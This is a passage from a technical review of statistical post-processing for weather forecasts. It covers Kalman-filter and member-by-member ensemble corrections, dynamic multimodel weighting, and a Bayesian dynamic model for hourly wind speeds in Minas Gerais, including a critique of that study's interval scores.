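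The Norwegian institute tried a Kalman filter for regression coefficients, but neither of these trials tested one. The Japan Meteorological Agency uses such a filter to predict station temperatures from nearby grid points. According to *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (2025), the filter can adapt after a station moves and start at a new station without years of data. The agency then spreads the corrected values over a 5 km grid, using weights that account for distance and topography.

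## Kalman corrections for ensembles and for several models at once

The filters described so far correct a single forecast. The simplest way to extend them to an ensemble is to subtract the estimated bias from every member. This shifts the ensemble but leaves its spread unchanged, which is usually too small. If the errors of the corrected ensemble mean have a standard deviation of 2 °C but the members have a standard deviation of only 1 °C, a 90% interval based on the members contains only 59% of the observations, even though no bias remains.

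A regression can make the problem worse. Correcting every member with the line $a + bx$ multiplies the spread by $b$. The best slope $b$ is well below 1 at long lead times, so the regression pulls the members together when the forecast is most uncertain.

The member-by-member method avoids this by treating the mean and the deviations from it separately:

$$\tilde{x}_i = a + b\bar{x} + \gamma\,(x_i - \bar{x}).$$

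With $a = -1.0$, $b = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1.5$, members of 8, 10 and 12 °C become 5.5, 8.5 and 11.5 °C, so the coldest member remains the coldest. Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem (2014), in *Ensemble post‐processing using member‐by‐member approaches*, point out that the method therefore preserves the rank correlations between places, times and variables, even though it corrects each one separately. EMOS produces a separate distribution for each place, time and variable, without these correlations.

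$\gamma$ can be chosen so that the average ensemble variance matches the mean squared error of the forecast, a condition that *Improving medium-range ensemble weather forecasts with hierarchical ensemble transformers* (2023) calls weak ensemble reliability. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2 °C, this requires $\gamma = 2$.

### A spread correction that drifts

The right correction to the spread also changes with time. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) reports that member-by-member corrections trained by season performed substantially better than those trained on the whole archive. The comparison does not separate the effects on the spread and the mean, but both corrections can change with the season or with a new version of the forecast model.

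Pinson (2012), in *Adaptive calibration of (u,v)-wind ensemble forecasts*, tracked both corrections with a recursion. The forecasts were of the west–east and south–north components of the wind. For each component, the corrected standard deviation was

$$\sigma^* = e^{g_0} + e^{g_1}\sigma ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ensemble and the exponentials keep both coefficients positive. If we ignore the correlation between the components, the update moves $g_0$ and $g_1$ in the direction of

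$$\frac{e^2}{\sigma^{*2}} - 1 ,$$

with $e$ the error of the corrected mean. If $\sigma^*$ is 2 m/s, an error of 3 m/s gives 1.25 and raises the spread, while an error of 1 m/s gives −0.75 and lowers it. When the spread is right, these values average zero.

Even 30 independent errors determine a standard deviation only to within about 13%, so the spread correction has to adapt slowly. Pinson tested several forgetting factors on data from 2007 and chose 0.996 per forecast. With two forecasts a day, this gives half the total weight to the latest 86 days. The recursion maximises a weighted likelihood because minimising the CRPS would have required a new fit to a sliding window each time.

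The test covered ECMWF forecasts at 4,560 grid points in Europe from December 2007 to November 2009, with ECMWF's own analysis as the reference. In the first two to three days of the forecasts, the correction improved the energy score, a version of the CRPS for several variables at once, by 5 to 25%, but the benefit then faded. It did not seem to depend on the season, which Pinson saw as a possible advantage of continuous updating. The test compared the corrected forecasts with raw ones, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from adapting. The RMSE of the ensemble mean also fell by 10 to 15% on the first day, so a good part of the improvement came from correcting the mean.

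### One filter for the whole ensemble

Pelosi, Medina and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Postprocessing Ensemble Numerical Weather Predictions*, used the ensemble in another way, to improve the updates of a Kalman filter. Their method is meant for places without a long training record. It works in a daily cycle:

1. The filter carries over yesterday's coefficients and increases their uncertainty.
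2. It applies one correction equation, with the same coefficients, to all members.
3. When the observation arrives, the filter calculates the surprise.
4. It updates the coefficients, using the ensemble's second-order statistics (its variances and covariances) as well as its mean.

A simplified filter, not their exact equations, shows why the spread is useful in the fourth step. Let the correction be a line with intercept $a_t$ and slope $b_t$, and suppose the correct input to this line is not the ensemble mean but an unknown value with mean $\bar{x}_t$ and variance $S_t^2$. With $\bar F_t = (1, \bar{x}_t)^{\top}$, the surprise has variance

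$$Q_t = \bar F_t^{\top}R_t\bar F_t + V + (\hat b_t^2 + R_{bb,t})\,S_t^2 ,$$

where $\hat b_t$ is the estimated slope and $R_{bb,t}$ its variance. The gain is

$$K_t = \frac{R_t\bar F_t}{Q_t}.$$

The only change from the earlier filter is the last term of $Q_t$. It makes the gain smaller when the members disagree.

In a numerical example with the slope fixed at 1, the intercept has variance 0.5 and the remaining noise has variance 1.5. If the members have a standard deviation of 1 °C, the gain is 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5 + 1) = 0.17, and an observation 3 °C warmer than predicted raises the intercept by 0.5 °C. If the members have a standard deviation of 3 °C, the gain is 0.05 and the same error raises the intercept by 0.14 °C. A large error on a day with such a wide spread probably reflects unpredictable weather rather than a changed bias.

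A filter with fixed variances cannot make this distinction. But the distinction helps only if the spread indicates the size of the error, and the spread gave very little information about it in the 40-day window of Gneiting and colleagues.

Pelosi and colleagues tested their method at 18 automatic weather stations in Campania, in southern Italy, using daily observations of 2-metre temperature and 10-metre wind speed from 2014 and 2015. The forecasts came from COSMO-LEPS, the COSMO consortium's regional ensemble, which starts from selected members of ECMWF's global ensemble. Its grid spacing is 7 km (COSMO, 2020).

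The new filter performed better than an adaptive MOS that also uses a Kalman filter but was designed for single forecasts. This comparison is the most informative because both methods adapt and differ mainly in how they use the ensemble. The new filter performed about as well as a member-by-member correction fitted to a batch of past data.

*Adaptive correction of ensemble forecasts*, a conference summary by Pelosi, Chirico and colleagues (2017), reports that the Kalman filter outperformed a running bias correction of the ensemble mean. The filter also often removed bias better than a member-by-member method whose coefficients minimised the CRPS. The member-by-member method had the advantage of correcting the spread, but it needed more training data.

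These strengths may largely cancel in the CRPS. If the errors of the ensemble mean have a standard deviation of 2 °C, a normal forecast distribution with the right spread and no bias has an average CRPS of 1.13 °C. Halving the spread raises it to 1.22 °C, and so does a bias of 0.8 °C with the right spread. However, the nominal 90% interval contains 59% of the observations when the spread is halved and 87% when the forecast is biased. Two methods with a similar CRPS can therefore be very different for a user who relies on the intervals.

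For a station with a few months of data, the filter looks like the better choice based on these results. With a longer record, the member-by-member method is probably safer if the spread matters. A forecaster could also combine a filter for the mean with a slower recursion for the spread, such as Pinson's. Eighteen stations in one region over two years are too few to settle how the methods would rank in other climates.

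### Uncertain coefficients and heavier tails

Even a perfect correction of the ensemble's own spread leaves out a source of uncertainty, because the coefficients themselves are estimates. Siegert, Sansom and Williams (2015), in *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration*, examined what happens when a regression ignores this. The usual practice with MOS is to insert the estimated coefficients into a normal distribution with mean $\hat a + \hat b x^*$ and variance $\hat c^2$, the estimated error variance. For $n$ independent training days with normal errors, the correct distribution is

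$$y^* \sim t_{n-2}\left(\hat a + \hat b x^*,\; \hat c^2\left[1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x^*-\bar x)^2}{\sum_t (x_t - \bar x)^2}\right]\right).$$

Here $x^*$ is the new forecast and $\bar x$ is the average of the forecasts in the training data. The term $1/n$ comes from uncertainty about the level of the line. The next term comes from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further the new forecast lies from $\bar x$. Student's $t$ distribution replaces the normal because $\hat c^2$ is also an estimate. Its tails are heavier than the normal's, especially when $n$ is small.

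With 20 training days and a new forecast one standard deviation from the average, the bracket is about 1.10, and the usual 90% interval contains 86.5% of the observations. Coverage drops to 84% at two standard deviations and 80% at three. If a regression is trained on a mild month, its intervals therefore miss most often on the first day of a heat wave. With 40 training days, coverage at one standard deviation is 88%.

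The two distributions differ more in the tails. In the 20-day example, the chance of an error larger than $3\hat c$ is 0.3% under the normal distribution and 1% under the $t$ distribution.

Prediction intervals for actual forecasts can fall further short of their nominal coverage. Siegert and colleagues corrected annual mean temperature forecasts from a Canadian climate model, using the previous 25 years for each fit. When they ignored the uncertainty of the coefficients, their 90% intervals contained 81% of the observations. Including that uncertainty raised the coverage to 89%.

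EMOS has no such formula, so the team used a bootstrap. They drew days at random from the training window, with replacement, to make a new training set of the same size, then refitted the coefficients. They did this 50 times for each forecast and averaged the 50 normal distributions. The average is wider than a typical one of the 50 and has heavier tails.

They applied this method to 8,879 two-day temperature forecasts for a grid point near New York City, from 1990 to 2014, with sliding windows of various lengths. One score was the ignorance score, $-\log_2 f(y)$, where $f$ is the forecast density and $y$ is the observation. It penalises a forecast heavily if the observation falls where the density is very low. The table gives the best window length.

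| Score | Uncertainty ignored | Uncertainty included |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 60 days | 50 days |
| Ignorance | 400 days | 50 days |

The 400-day window did better because it reduced the uncertainty of the coefficients, and so the penalty for ignoring that uncertainty, not because the bias was steady for more than a year. Once the forecast distribution included the uncertainty, the shorter window's ability to follow changes outweighed its noisier coefficients. The CRPS is much less sensitive to the tails, so it favoured a short window whether or not the uncertainty was included. The bootstrap slightly overcorrected, making the 50-day distributions a little too wide.

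The Kalman filter automatically includes the uncertainty of the coefficients in its predictive variance, $F_t^{\top}R_tF_t + V$, whose first term corresponds to the terms after the 1 in the regression formula. If $V$ is unknown, as in Raphael's filter, the forecast again has a $t$ distribution. With coefficients that never change and no prior information, a Bayesian DLM gives exactly the regression formula above. If the coefficients change, the additional variance $W$ keeps their uncertainty from shrinking to zero.

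This is an advantage over a short-window regression that uses only the fitted coefficients, but not over one that applies the formula or the bootstrap. The filter can also understate the uncertainty, because when a forecaster fixes $V$ and $W$ by hand, the resulting normal distribution ignores uncertainty in their values.

### Forecasts as predictors in a dynamic regression

Several weather models often forecast the same quantity, and their relative accuracy can change with the season or after an upgrade. The prototype of the National Blend of Models gave more weight to models with smaller recent errors. This weighting doesn't account for the possibility that two good models make the same mistakes.

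Suppose models A and B have errors with a standard deviation of 2 °C and a correlation of 0.9, while model C has independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 °C. Weights inversely proportional to the errors are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.29, and the combination has an RMSE of 1.56 °C. The best weights are 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38, with more weight on C because A and B largely duplicate each other. Both these weights and equal weights give an RMSE of 1.54 °C. Even knowing the error correlations perfectly reduces the RMSE by less than 2% in this example, which helps to explain why Veenhuis found diminishing returns from more elaborate weighting.

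McAlinn and West (2017), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, let such weights change by using the forecasts of $J$ models as predictors in a DLM:

$$y_t = \theta_{0,t} + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\theta_{j,t}\,x_{j,t} + \nu_t, \qquad \nu_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, v_t),$$
$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \omega_t, \qquad \omega_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, v_t W_t).$$

The predictor $x_{j,t}$ is an unknown value whose distribution is the forecast distribution of model $j$. The intercept $\theta_{0,t}$ corrects a bias in the combination, and the coefficients need not be positive or add up to 1. A discount factor determines $W_t$, and a similar rule lets the noise variance $v_t$ change over time.

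If the coefficients were known and model $j$ forecast a mean of $h_j$ and a variance of $H_j$, the combined forecast would have

$$\text{mean} = \theta_0 + \sum_j\theta_j h_j, \qquad \text{variance} = v + \sum_j\theta_j^2H_j .$$

For example, suppose two models forecast 10 and 12 °C with variances of 1 and 4, and $\theta_0 = 0.5$, $\theta_1 = 0.6$, $\theta_2 = 0.3$ and $v = 1$. The combined mean is 10.1 °C and the variance is 1 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.72, so the standard deviation is 1.3 °C. The term $\theta_j^2H_j$ has the same role as $\hat b_t^2S_t^2$ in the simplified ensemble filter.

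The coefficients are also unknown, and they multiply the unknown $x_{j,t}$, so the Kalman equations no longer give an exact answer. McAlinn and West estimate both by simulation. They developed the method for economic series and applied it to quarterly US inflation, where it improved forecast accuracy. They recommend a separate synthesis for each forecast horizon, because a model that does well one step ahead may do poorly several steps ahead.

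Inflation is a single series with four values a year. A weather service would have to repeat the simulation for thousands of stations and many lead times, so updating rules that need less computation are attractive.

### Learning the weights for electricity demand

Gonzalez, Brayshaw and Ziel (2021), in *A new approach to extended-range multimodel forecasting*, tested two such rules from sequential learning, a branch of machine learning, on forecasts of weekly electricity demand up to five weeks ahead. The rules shift weight towards the predictors that would have reduced recent losses, without assuming a probability model for the weights.

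The loss depends on the quantile being forecast. For quantile $q$, a forecast $\hat y$ and an outcome $y$, the pinball loss is

$$L_q(\hat y, y) = \begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y \ge \hat y,\\ (1-q)(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y < \hat y.\end{cases}$$

For the median it is half the absolute error, and its average over all quantiles is half the CRPS. In its basic form, one of the two rules, the exponentiated gradient algorithm, updates the weights by

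$$w_{j,t+1} = \frac{w_{j,t}\,e^{-\eta g_{j,t}}}{\sum_i w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta g_{i,t}}},$$

where $g_{j,t}$ is the rate at which the loss rises with the weight of predictor $j$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

Suppose two models forecast median demands of 30 and 34 GW, and each has a weight of 0.5. The combined forecast is 32 GW, but demand turns out to be 31 GW. The combined forecast was too high, so $g$ is half of each model's forecast, 15 and 17. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weights become 0.55 and 0.45. The same two forecasts would now give 31.8 GW.

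The learning rate acts much like the gain of a Kalman filter, but the algorithm does not calculate how uncertain the weights are. Gonzalez and colleagues added a forgetting factor for older results and a minimum weight for each predictor, so that a model that had done badly could recover. The other rule, Bernstein online aggregation, also adjusts its learning rate over time.

The forecasts came twice a week from ECMWF and NCEP. A statistical model converted temperatures into the part of national demand that depends on the weather, so the study tested temperature forecasts more than forecasts of metered demand. The 21 predictors included quantiles from both forecast systems, quantiles of the climatology, the previous week's demand and demand in the same week a year earlier. The algorithms learned separate weights for each of 19 quantiles and each lead week, and the team scored the results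 for 2002–2010.

For UK demand, the algorithms lowered the estimated CRPS by about 5% in week 2 and by 7 to 16% in weeks 3 to 5, compared with equal weights for ECMWF and NCEP. In week 1 they also improved on equal weights, but not on ECMWF alone. NCEP was much less accurate at that range, so equal weighting was a poor choice.

The team also used the whole test period to calculate, in hindsight, the best fixed weights for the forecast-model predictors. The sequential algorithms, including the versions restricted to the same predictors, still had lower losses than these weights in weeks 3 to 5. This is good evidence that changing the weights helped at those lead times. In week 1, the best fixed linear combination had a lower loss than the sequential algorithms.

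Part of the improvement at long lead times came from relying more on the climatology. The ECMWF quantiles had most of the weight in week 1, but much of it had moved to the climatology by weeks 3 and 5. The regression slope below 1 in Hamill's test had a similar effect. Adding predictors based on past weather significantly improved both algorithms in weeks 3 to 5. Gonzalez and colleagues consider the reasons for the improvement unclear and suggest that the algorithms may partly be removing leftover bias.

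The algorithm with a constant learning rate was significantly better in weeks 3 to 5 than the one with a varying rate. The team had tuned the constant on two years of data. A well-chosen constant learning rate can be enough, as can a well-chosen constant gain in a Kalman filter.

Both algorithms also had a lower estimated CRPS than EMOS in weeks 3 to 5, but the team fitted EMOS only once, to the first two years of data. Refitting it on a sliding window would have made the comparison fairer. Tests for Germany, France and Spain, and for wind power as well as demand, supported the same overall conclusions, although the ranking against the benchmarks varied with the region and the method.

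## A Bayesian dynamic model for wind speed in Minas Gerais

Gomes and colleagues tested their proposed model on hourly wind speeds in Minas Gerais, a state in southeastern Brazil with plateaus and rugged hills between 100 and 2,800 m above sea level. Its savanna changes enough between the rainy and dry seasons to alter the drag of the ground on the wind. A forecast model with coarse grid cells is therefore likely to have a wind bias that varies with place and season.

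The forecasts came from Eta, a regional model with 15 km cells that Brazil's Center for Weather Forecasting and Climate Studies runs up to 11 days ahead. No ensemble of different model versions existed, so the team built one from successive daily runs. Up to ten runs started on different days provide a forecast for any hour. The team averaged these forecasts, giving the latest run no more weight than one started more than a week earlier. The latest run alone might well have been more accurate, so the raw ensemble mean is an easy benchmark to beat.

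The observations were wind speeds at a height of 10 m from October 2015 to September 2017. The team tested the models at 59 stations on 20 randomly drawn days from each season, 80 in all. They fitted every model to the preceding 10 days and then predicted the next 24 hours.

### Calm hours and skewed winds

Wind in Minas Gerais is usually weak. The stations often record exactly zero and rarely more than 6 m/s. A normal distribution fits these speeds badly because they have a spike at zero and a long tail to the right.

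*Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022) describes two common static solutions, which model either the wind speed or its square root with a normal distribution cut off at zero. Both rule out negative speeds, but they also assign zero probability to a speed of exactly zero.

Gomes and colleagues instead assume that an unseen, normally distributed variable $X_t(s)$ lies behind the wind speed $Y_t(s)$ at station $s$ in hour $t$. The Box–Cox transform, a family of power transforms, links the two:

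$$X = \frac{Y^{\lambda}-1}{\lambda}\;\;(\lambda \neq 0), \qquad X = \log Y\;\;(\lambda = 0).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the transform only subtracts 1, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it is essentially a square root. A speed of zero corresponds to $X = -1/\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is positive. The model treats any lower value of $X$ as a calm hour:

$$Y_t(s) = \begin{cases}\left(1+\lambda X_t(s)\right)^{1/\lambda} & \text{if } X_t(s) > -1/\lambda,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

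This approach, called censoring, assigns all the probability below the threshold to a speed of zero, whereas truncating the distribution would spread that probability over the positive speeds.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and the forecast for $X$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The median wind speed is then 1.0 m/s. The central 90% interval for $X$, from −1.64 to 1.64, corresponds to wind speeds from 0.03 to 3.3 m/s, which extend much further above the median than below it. The chance of a calm hour is the probability that $X$ is below −2, or 2.3%.

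The team re-estimated $\lambda$ for each test day. The estimates lay between 0.4 and 0.7, with higher values in spring and summer, when winds were stronger and less skewed. This range includes the square root but excludes the logarithm, which is often recommended for wind.

### Coefficients that change every hour

The regression applies to the transformed wind speed, and its coefficients $\theta_t$ can change from hour to hour:

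$$X_t(s) = F_t(s)^{\top}\theta_t + \varepsilon_t(s), \qquad \theta_t = G\,\theta_{t-1} + \omega_t .$$

The first equation is MOS with moving coefficients, and the second describes how they move. The vector of predictors is

$$F_t(s) = \left(1,\ \bar f,\ \text{roughness},\ \text{elevation},\ \text{latitude},\ \text{longitude},\ 1,\ 0\right)^{\top},$$

where $\bar f$ is the ensemble mean interpolated to the station. The roughness length measures how strongly vegetation and terrain slow the wind near the ground. The team estimated it for each station, month and hour of the day.

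The model does not transform the ensemble mean, so the relation between the ensemble mean and the wind speed is curved. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and the invented equation $X = -1 + 0.4\bar f$, a rise in the ensemble mean from 1 to 3 m/s adds 0.7 m/s to the median forecast, while the same increase from 5 to 7 m/s adds 1.4 m/s. The square-root model in the 2022 comparison also takes the square root of the forecasts, so the relation is closer to a straight line.

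All 59 stations share the same eight coefficients, so two stations can have different corrections only if their predictors differ. If a station stands behind a row of trees and always reads 1 m/s below its neighbours, the model has no coefficient for that error and treats it as new noise every hour. The pooled regressions of 2005 had the same weakness. A separate slowly changing intercept for each station would remove much of this error but add 59 coefficients.

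The first six coefficients follow random walks, like the bias in the filter for a single station. The last two describe a daily cycle, and $G$ rotates them by 15 degrees an hour:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a_t \\ b_t \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\frac{2\pi}{24} & \sin\frac{2\pi}{24} \\ -\sin\frac{2\pi}{24} & \cos\frac{2\pi}{24} \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a_{t-1} \\ b_{t-1} \end{pmatrix} + \text{noise}.$$

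Only $a_t$ enters the forecast, because the last two elements of $F_t$ are 1 and 0. Without noise, its value $h$ hours later is

$$a_{t+h} = a_t\cos\frac{2\pi h}{24} + b_t\sin\frac{2\pi h}{24}.$$

If $a_t = 0.6$ and $b_t = 0.8$, the cycle adds 0.6 to the transformed wind speed now and 0.8 in six hours, and subtracts 0.6 in twelve. It reaches its maximum of 1.0 after about three and a half hours and returns to 0.6 after a day. The noise lets the height and timing of the cycle change slowly.

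Such a cycle can correct an error that ordinary MOS cannot. Suppose the wind rises and falls by 1 m/s around its mean each day, and the forecast predicts the same cycle three hours late. The error then swings by 0.77 m/s in each direction. Multiplying the forecast by the best slope reduces the swing only to 0.71 m/s, because a slope cannot shift the cycle in time. Adding a second cycle with the right timing removes the error completely.

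A single sine curve rises and falls symmetrically, while real wind may pick up quickly in the morning and die down slowly. *Quality Control in Weather Monitoring with Dynamic Linear Models* (2022) instead uses a free-form seasonal block in a DLM for hourly station data and forecasts. This block can represent any daily pattern but has more values to estimate.

### Discount factors and memory

The noise $\omega_t$ has a variance matrix $W_t$. For eight coefficients this matrix has 36 separate entries, far too many to choose by hand. A discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1 replaces them with a single number. If $C_{t-1}$ is the variance matrix of the coefficients after the last update, the rule is

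$$W_t = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,G\,C_{t-1}G^{\top}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_t = \frac{1}{\delta}\,G\,C_{t-1}G^{\top}.$$

Each hour the variance of every coefficient grows by the same percentage before the new observations arrive. With $\delta = 0.99$ it grows by 1.0%, and with $\delta = 0.95$ by 5.3%. With $\delta = 1$ it does not grow, and the model becomes an ordinary regression with fixed coefficients.

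The effect is easiest to follow for a single bias with noise variance $V$. The Kalman update then becomes

$$\frac{1}{C_t} = \frac{\delta}{C_{t-1}} + \frac{1}{V}.$$

The quantity $1/C_t$ is the information about the bias, and $1/V$ is the information in one observation. Every hour the filter keeps a fraction $\delta$ of the old information and adds one new observation. With $\delta = 0.99$, the total settles at the equivalent of 100 observations, because the 1% lost each hour equals the one observation gained. In general it settles at $1/(1-\delta)$ observations, and the filter becomes a decaying average with $\alpha = 1-\delta$.

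Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010), in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, give the same result for regression coefficients. An observation $i$ steps old has weight $\delta^i$, and the effective window size is $1/(1-\delta)$. They suggest that this forgetting may be roughly comparable to a sliding window. The table shows what this means for hourly data.

| Discount per hour | Effective memory | Hours that carry half the weight | Weight within the latest 240 hours |
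|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 hours | 7 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 20 hours | 14 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 100 hours | 69 | 91% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 hours | 693 | 21% |

A model's memory depends on both the discount factor and the time step. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a memory of about three months with daily data and about four days with hourly data.

Gomes and colleagues chose a discount of 0.99 for the first six coefficients and 0.95 for the two in the daily cycle, because a single discount would make the cycle change as fast as the slope. The 0.95 discount gives a memory of 20 hours, so the forecast of tomorrow's cycle depends mostly on the past day. Using separate discounts, known as component discounting, multiplies the variances within each block of coefficients by the same factor. According to *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018), this preserves the correlations within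 a block but weakens those between blocks.

A drawback of repeated discounting is that the variance grows exponentially while data are missing, whereas with a fixed $W$ it grows by the same amount each hour. An hourly discount of 0.99 multiplies the variance by 11 over a ten-day gap. This hardly matters in Minas Gerais, because the 59 stations rarely all fail at once, but it could matter for a filter at one remote station.

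### Errors that share a variance or a region

The team fitted three dynamic models and, for comparison, their static versions, with the discount factors set to 1. The simplest pair is MOS and dynamic MOS (DMOS), whose errors are independent between stations.

The second pair allows errors at nearby stations to resemble each other. The static version is geostatistical output perturbation (GOP), and the team called its dynamic version DGOP. The correlation between errors at two stations a distance $d$ apart is

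$$e^{-\phi d}.$$

The correlation falls to 0.05 at a distance of about $3/\phi$, known as the practical range. The estimated range varied between 20 and 90 km over the year. With a range of 60 km, stations 20 km apart have a correlation of 0.37.

DGOP also lets the error variance change, with a discount factor of its own. Let $\varphi_t$ be the precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. It evolves as

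$$\varphi_t = \frac{\gamma_t}{\delta_V}\,\varphi_{t-1},$$

where $\gamma_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1 with mean $\delta_V$. The step leaves the expected precision unchanged but makes it less certain. Woitschig and West (2026), in *Bayesian Dynamic Modeling of Realized Volatility in Financial Asset Price Forecasting*, write out the resulting update for a single series. If $s_{t-1}$ is the old estimate of the variance, $n_{t-1}$ the amount of information behind it, $e_t$ the surprise and $q_t$ its predicted variance, then

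$$n_t = \delta_V n_{t-1} + 1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,\frac{\delta_V n_{t-1} + e_t^2/q_t}{n_t}.$$

With $\delta_V = 0.99$, $n_t$ settles at 100. An error twice its predicted standard deviation then raises the variance estimate by 3%.

Gomes and colleagues expect this changing variance to produce heavy tails, since the forecast has a Student's $t$ distribution. The effect must be tiny here because all stations share one variance. Each hour therefore adds 59 degrees of freedom rather than one, and the total approaches 5,900, which makes the $t$ distribution practically normal.

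The last two models, spatial EMOS (SEMOS) and its dynamic version, STEMOS, combine spatial correlation with EMOS. As in ordinary EMOS, the error variance at each station depends on the ensemble spread. STEMOS can therefore widen the forecast distribution at one station and narrow it at another in the same hour. It also reproduced the tails of the errors better than the other models.

### Fitting by simulation

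If $\lambda$, the variances and the spatial correlation were known and no hour was calm, the Kalman filter alone would give the exact answer. They are unknown, so the team used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws a long series of plausible values for all the unknown quantities. Each round has four steps:

1. The program draws values for the missing observations. It also draws a value of $X$ below the threshold for each calm hour, since a reading of zero reveals only that $X$ was somewhere below it.
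2. It runs the Kalman filter forward through the 240 hours, using the current values of the other parameters.
3. It draws the coefficients for the last hour from the filter's final distribution, then works backwards and draws the coefficients for every earlier hour.
4. It proposes small changes to $\lambda$ and the other fixed parameters and accepts or rejects them according to how well they fit. This is a Metropolis step.

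The backward pass is necessary because the Metropolis step requires a complete history of the coefficients consistent with the data from all 240 hours, and the filter's estimate for an early hour uses only the data up to that hour. Laine (2019), in *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models for Time Series Analysis*, distinguishes this estimate from the smoothed one, which uses the whole record.

With a discount factor, the backward draw has a simple form for a coefficient that follows a random walk. Given the value already drawn for the next hour, the distribution is

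$$\theta_t \mid \theta_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left((1-\delta)\,m_t + \delta\,\theta_{t+1},\; (1-\delta)\,C_t\right).$$

Suppose the filter's estimate for the current hour is 1.00 with a variance of 0.04, and the value drawn for the next hour is 1.20. With $\delta = 0.99$, the draw for the current hour has a mean of 1.198 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The draws therefore form a smooth path, while independent draws from the filter's hourly distributions would fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

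The team ran 12,500 rounds, discarded the first 500 and kept every fifth of the rest, which left 2,400 sets of parameters. Each set produces one simulation of wind speed over the next 24 hours, and together the simulations account for the uncertainty about $\lambda$, the coefficients and the noise.

On a laptop, static and dynamic MOS each took 38 minutes to fit, GOP and DGOP 47, and SEMOS and STEMOS 66. Letting the coefficients change therefore added almost no time, and the simulation accounted for nearly all of the run time. Because fitting takes this long, Gomes and colleagues recommend the method only for medium-term and long-term forecasts.

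The forecast depends only on the coefficients of the last hour, which the forward filter supplies without the backward pass. A forecaster could therefore make the method much faster by fixing $\lambda$ at 0.5 and running the filter alone, with some approximation for the calm hours. The forecast would then ignore the uncertainty about $\lambda$, which is probably small because every training period has thousands of observations.

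### Results at the 59 stations

The table gives the average scores for the 80 test days. The index of agreement is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a constant forecast of the mean.

| | MAE (m/s) | RMSE (m/s) | Index of agreement | Interval score | Minutes per fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble mean | 1.66 | 1.95 | 0.48 | – | – |
| MOS | 1.07 | 1.32 | 0.44 | 21.9 | 38 |
| GOP | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0.42 | 78.7 | 47 |
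| SEMOS | 1.08 | 1.33 | 0.42 | 46.2 | 66 |
| DMOS | 0.94 | 1.17 | 0.57 | 4.1 | 38 |
| DGOP | 0.94 | 1.19 | 0.58 | 4.4 | 47 |
| STEMOS | 0.94 | 1.19 | 0.58 | 4.5 | 66 |

The raw forecasts usually overestimated wind speed. Static MOS removed most of this bias, reducing the mean absolute error from 1.66 to 1.07 m/s. All three dynamic models reduced it by another 12%, to 0.94 m/s. The static regression accounted for about four fifths of the total improvement, and letting its coefficients change over time accounted for the rest.

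The static models had smaller errors than the raw ensemble mean but a lower index of agreement, probably because their forecasts varied too little. The dynamic models did better on both measures.

Gomes and colleagues also split the errors into amplitude and phase parts. For forecasts with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s_x$, observations with mean $\bar y$ and standard deviation $s_y$, and a correlation $r$ between them, such a split follows from the identity

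$$\text{RMSE}^2 = (\bar x - \bar y)^2 + (s_x - s_y)^2 + 2 s_x s_y (1-r).$$

The first two terms measure amplitude errors, in the level and the variability. The last measures the phase error, which arises when the forecast wind rises or falls at the wrong time. In every season the phase error was smaller for the dynamic models than for the static ones. All six models include a daily cycle, so a constant delay should not explain this difference, but only the dynamic models can adjust to a delay that changes within the ten days.

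### Interval scores that are too bad to be true

The largest difference in the table is in the interval score, which falls from 21.9 with static MOS to 4.1 with dynamic MOS. Simple arithmetic makes it hard to believe that letting the coefficients change made the prediction intervals five times better, as these scores would imply.

The penalty for a miss at the 90% level is 20 times its distance from the interval, so a point forecast treated as an interval of zero width scores 20 times its mean absolute error. For static MOS that is 21.4, slightly better than its actual score. A normal distribution with the right width scores 4.1 times its standard deviation, or about 5.4 for errors with an RMSE of 1.32 m/s. A static regression with sensible intervals should therefore have scored fairly close to the dynamic models.

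The spatial models' scores are even stranger. If the point forecast lies inside the interval, the score cannot exceed the width of the interval plus 20 times the absolute error. For GOP, 20 times the mean absolute error is again 21.4, so a score of 78.7 requires an average interval width of at least 57 m/s, nearly ten times the strongest winds the stations usually record.

A small number of failed fits could produce such averages. The rank histograms, which show how often the observations fall in each part of the forecast distribution, looked similar for all six corrected forecasts, so most static intervals must have been about as good as the dynamic ones. The back-transform also magnifies large values, especially when $\lambda$ is small. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an upper limit of 10 on the transformed scale becomes 1,024 m/s. Gomes and colleagues do not discuss a cause, so this explanation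 is a guess, but the fivefold improvement is not good evidence for dynamic coefficients. The 12% reduction in the mean absolute error is more credible.

### Why spatial correlation did not help

DGOP and STEMOS had the same mean absolute error as DMOS and slightly worse RMSE and interval scores. DMOS also did clearly better on two criteria of how well the models fit the data.

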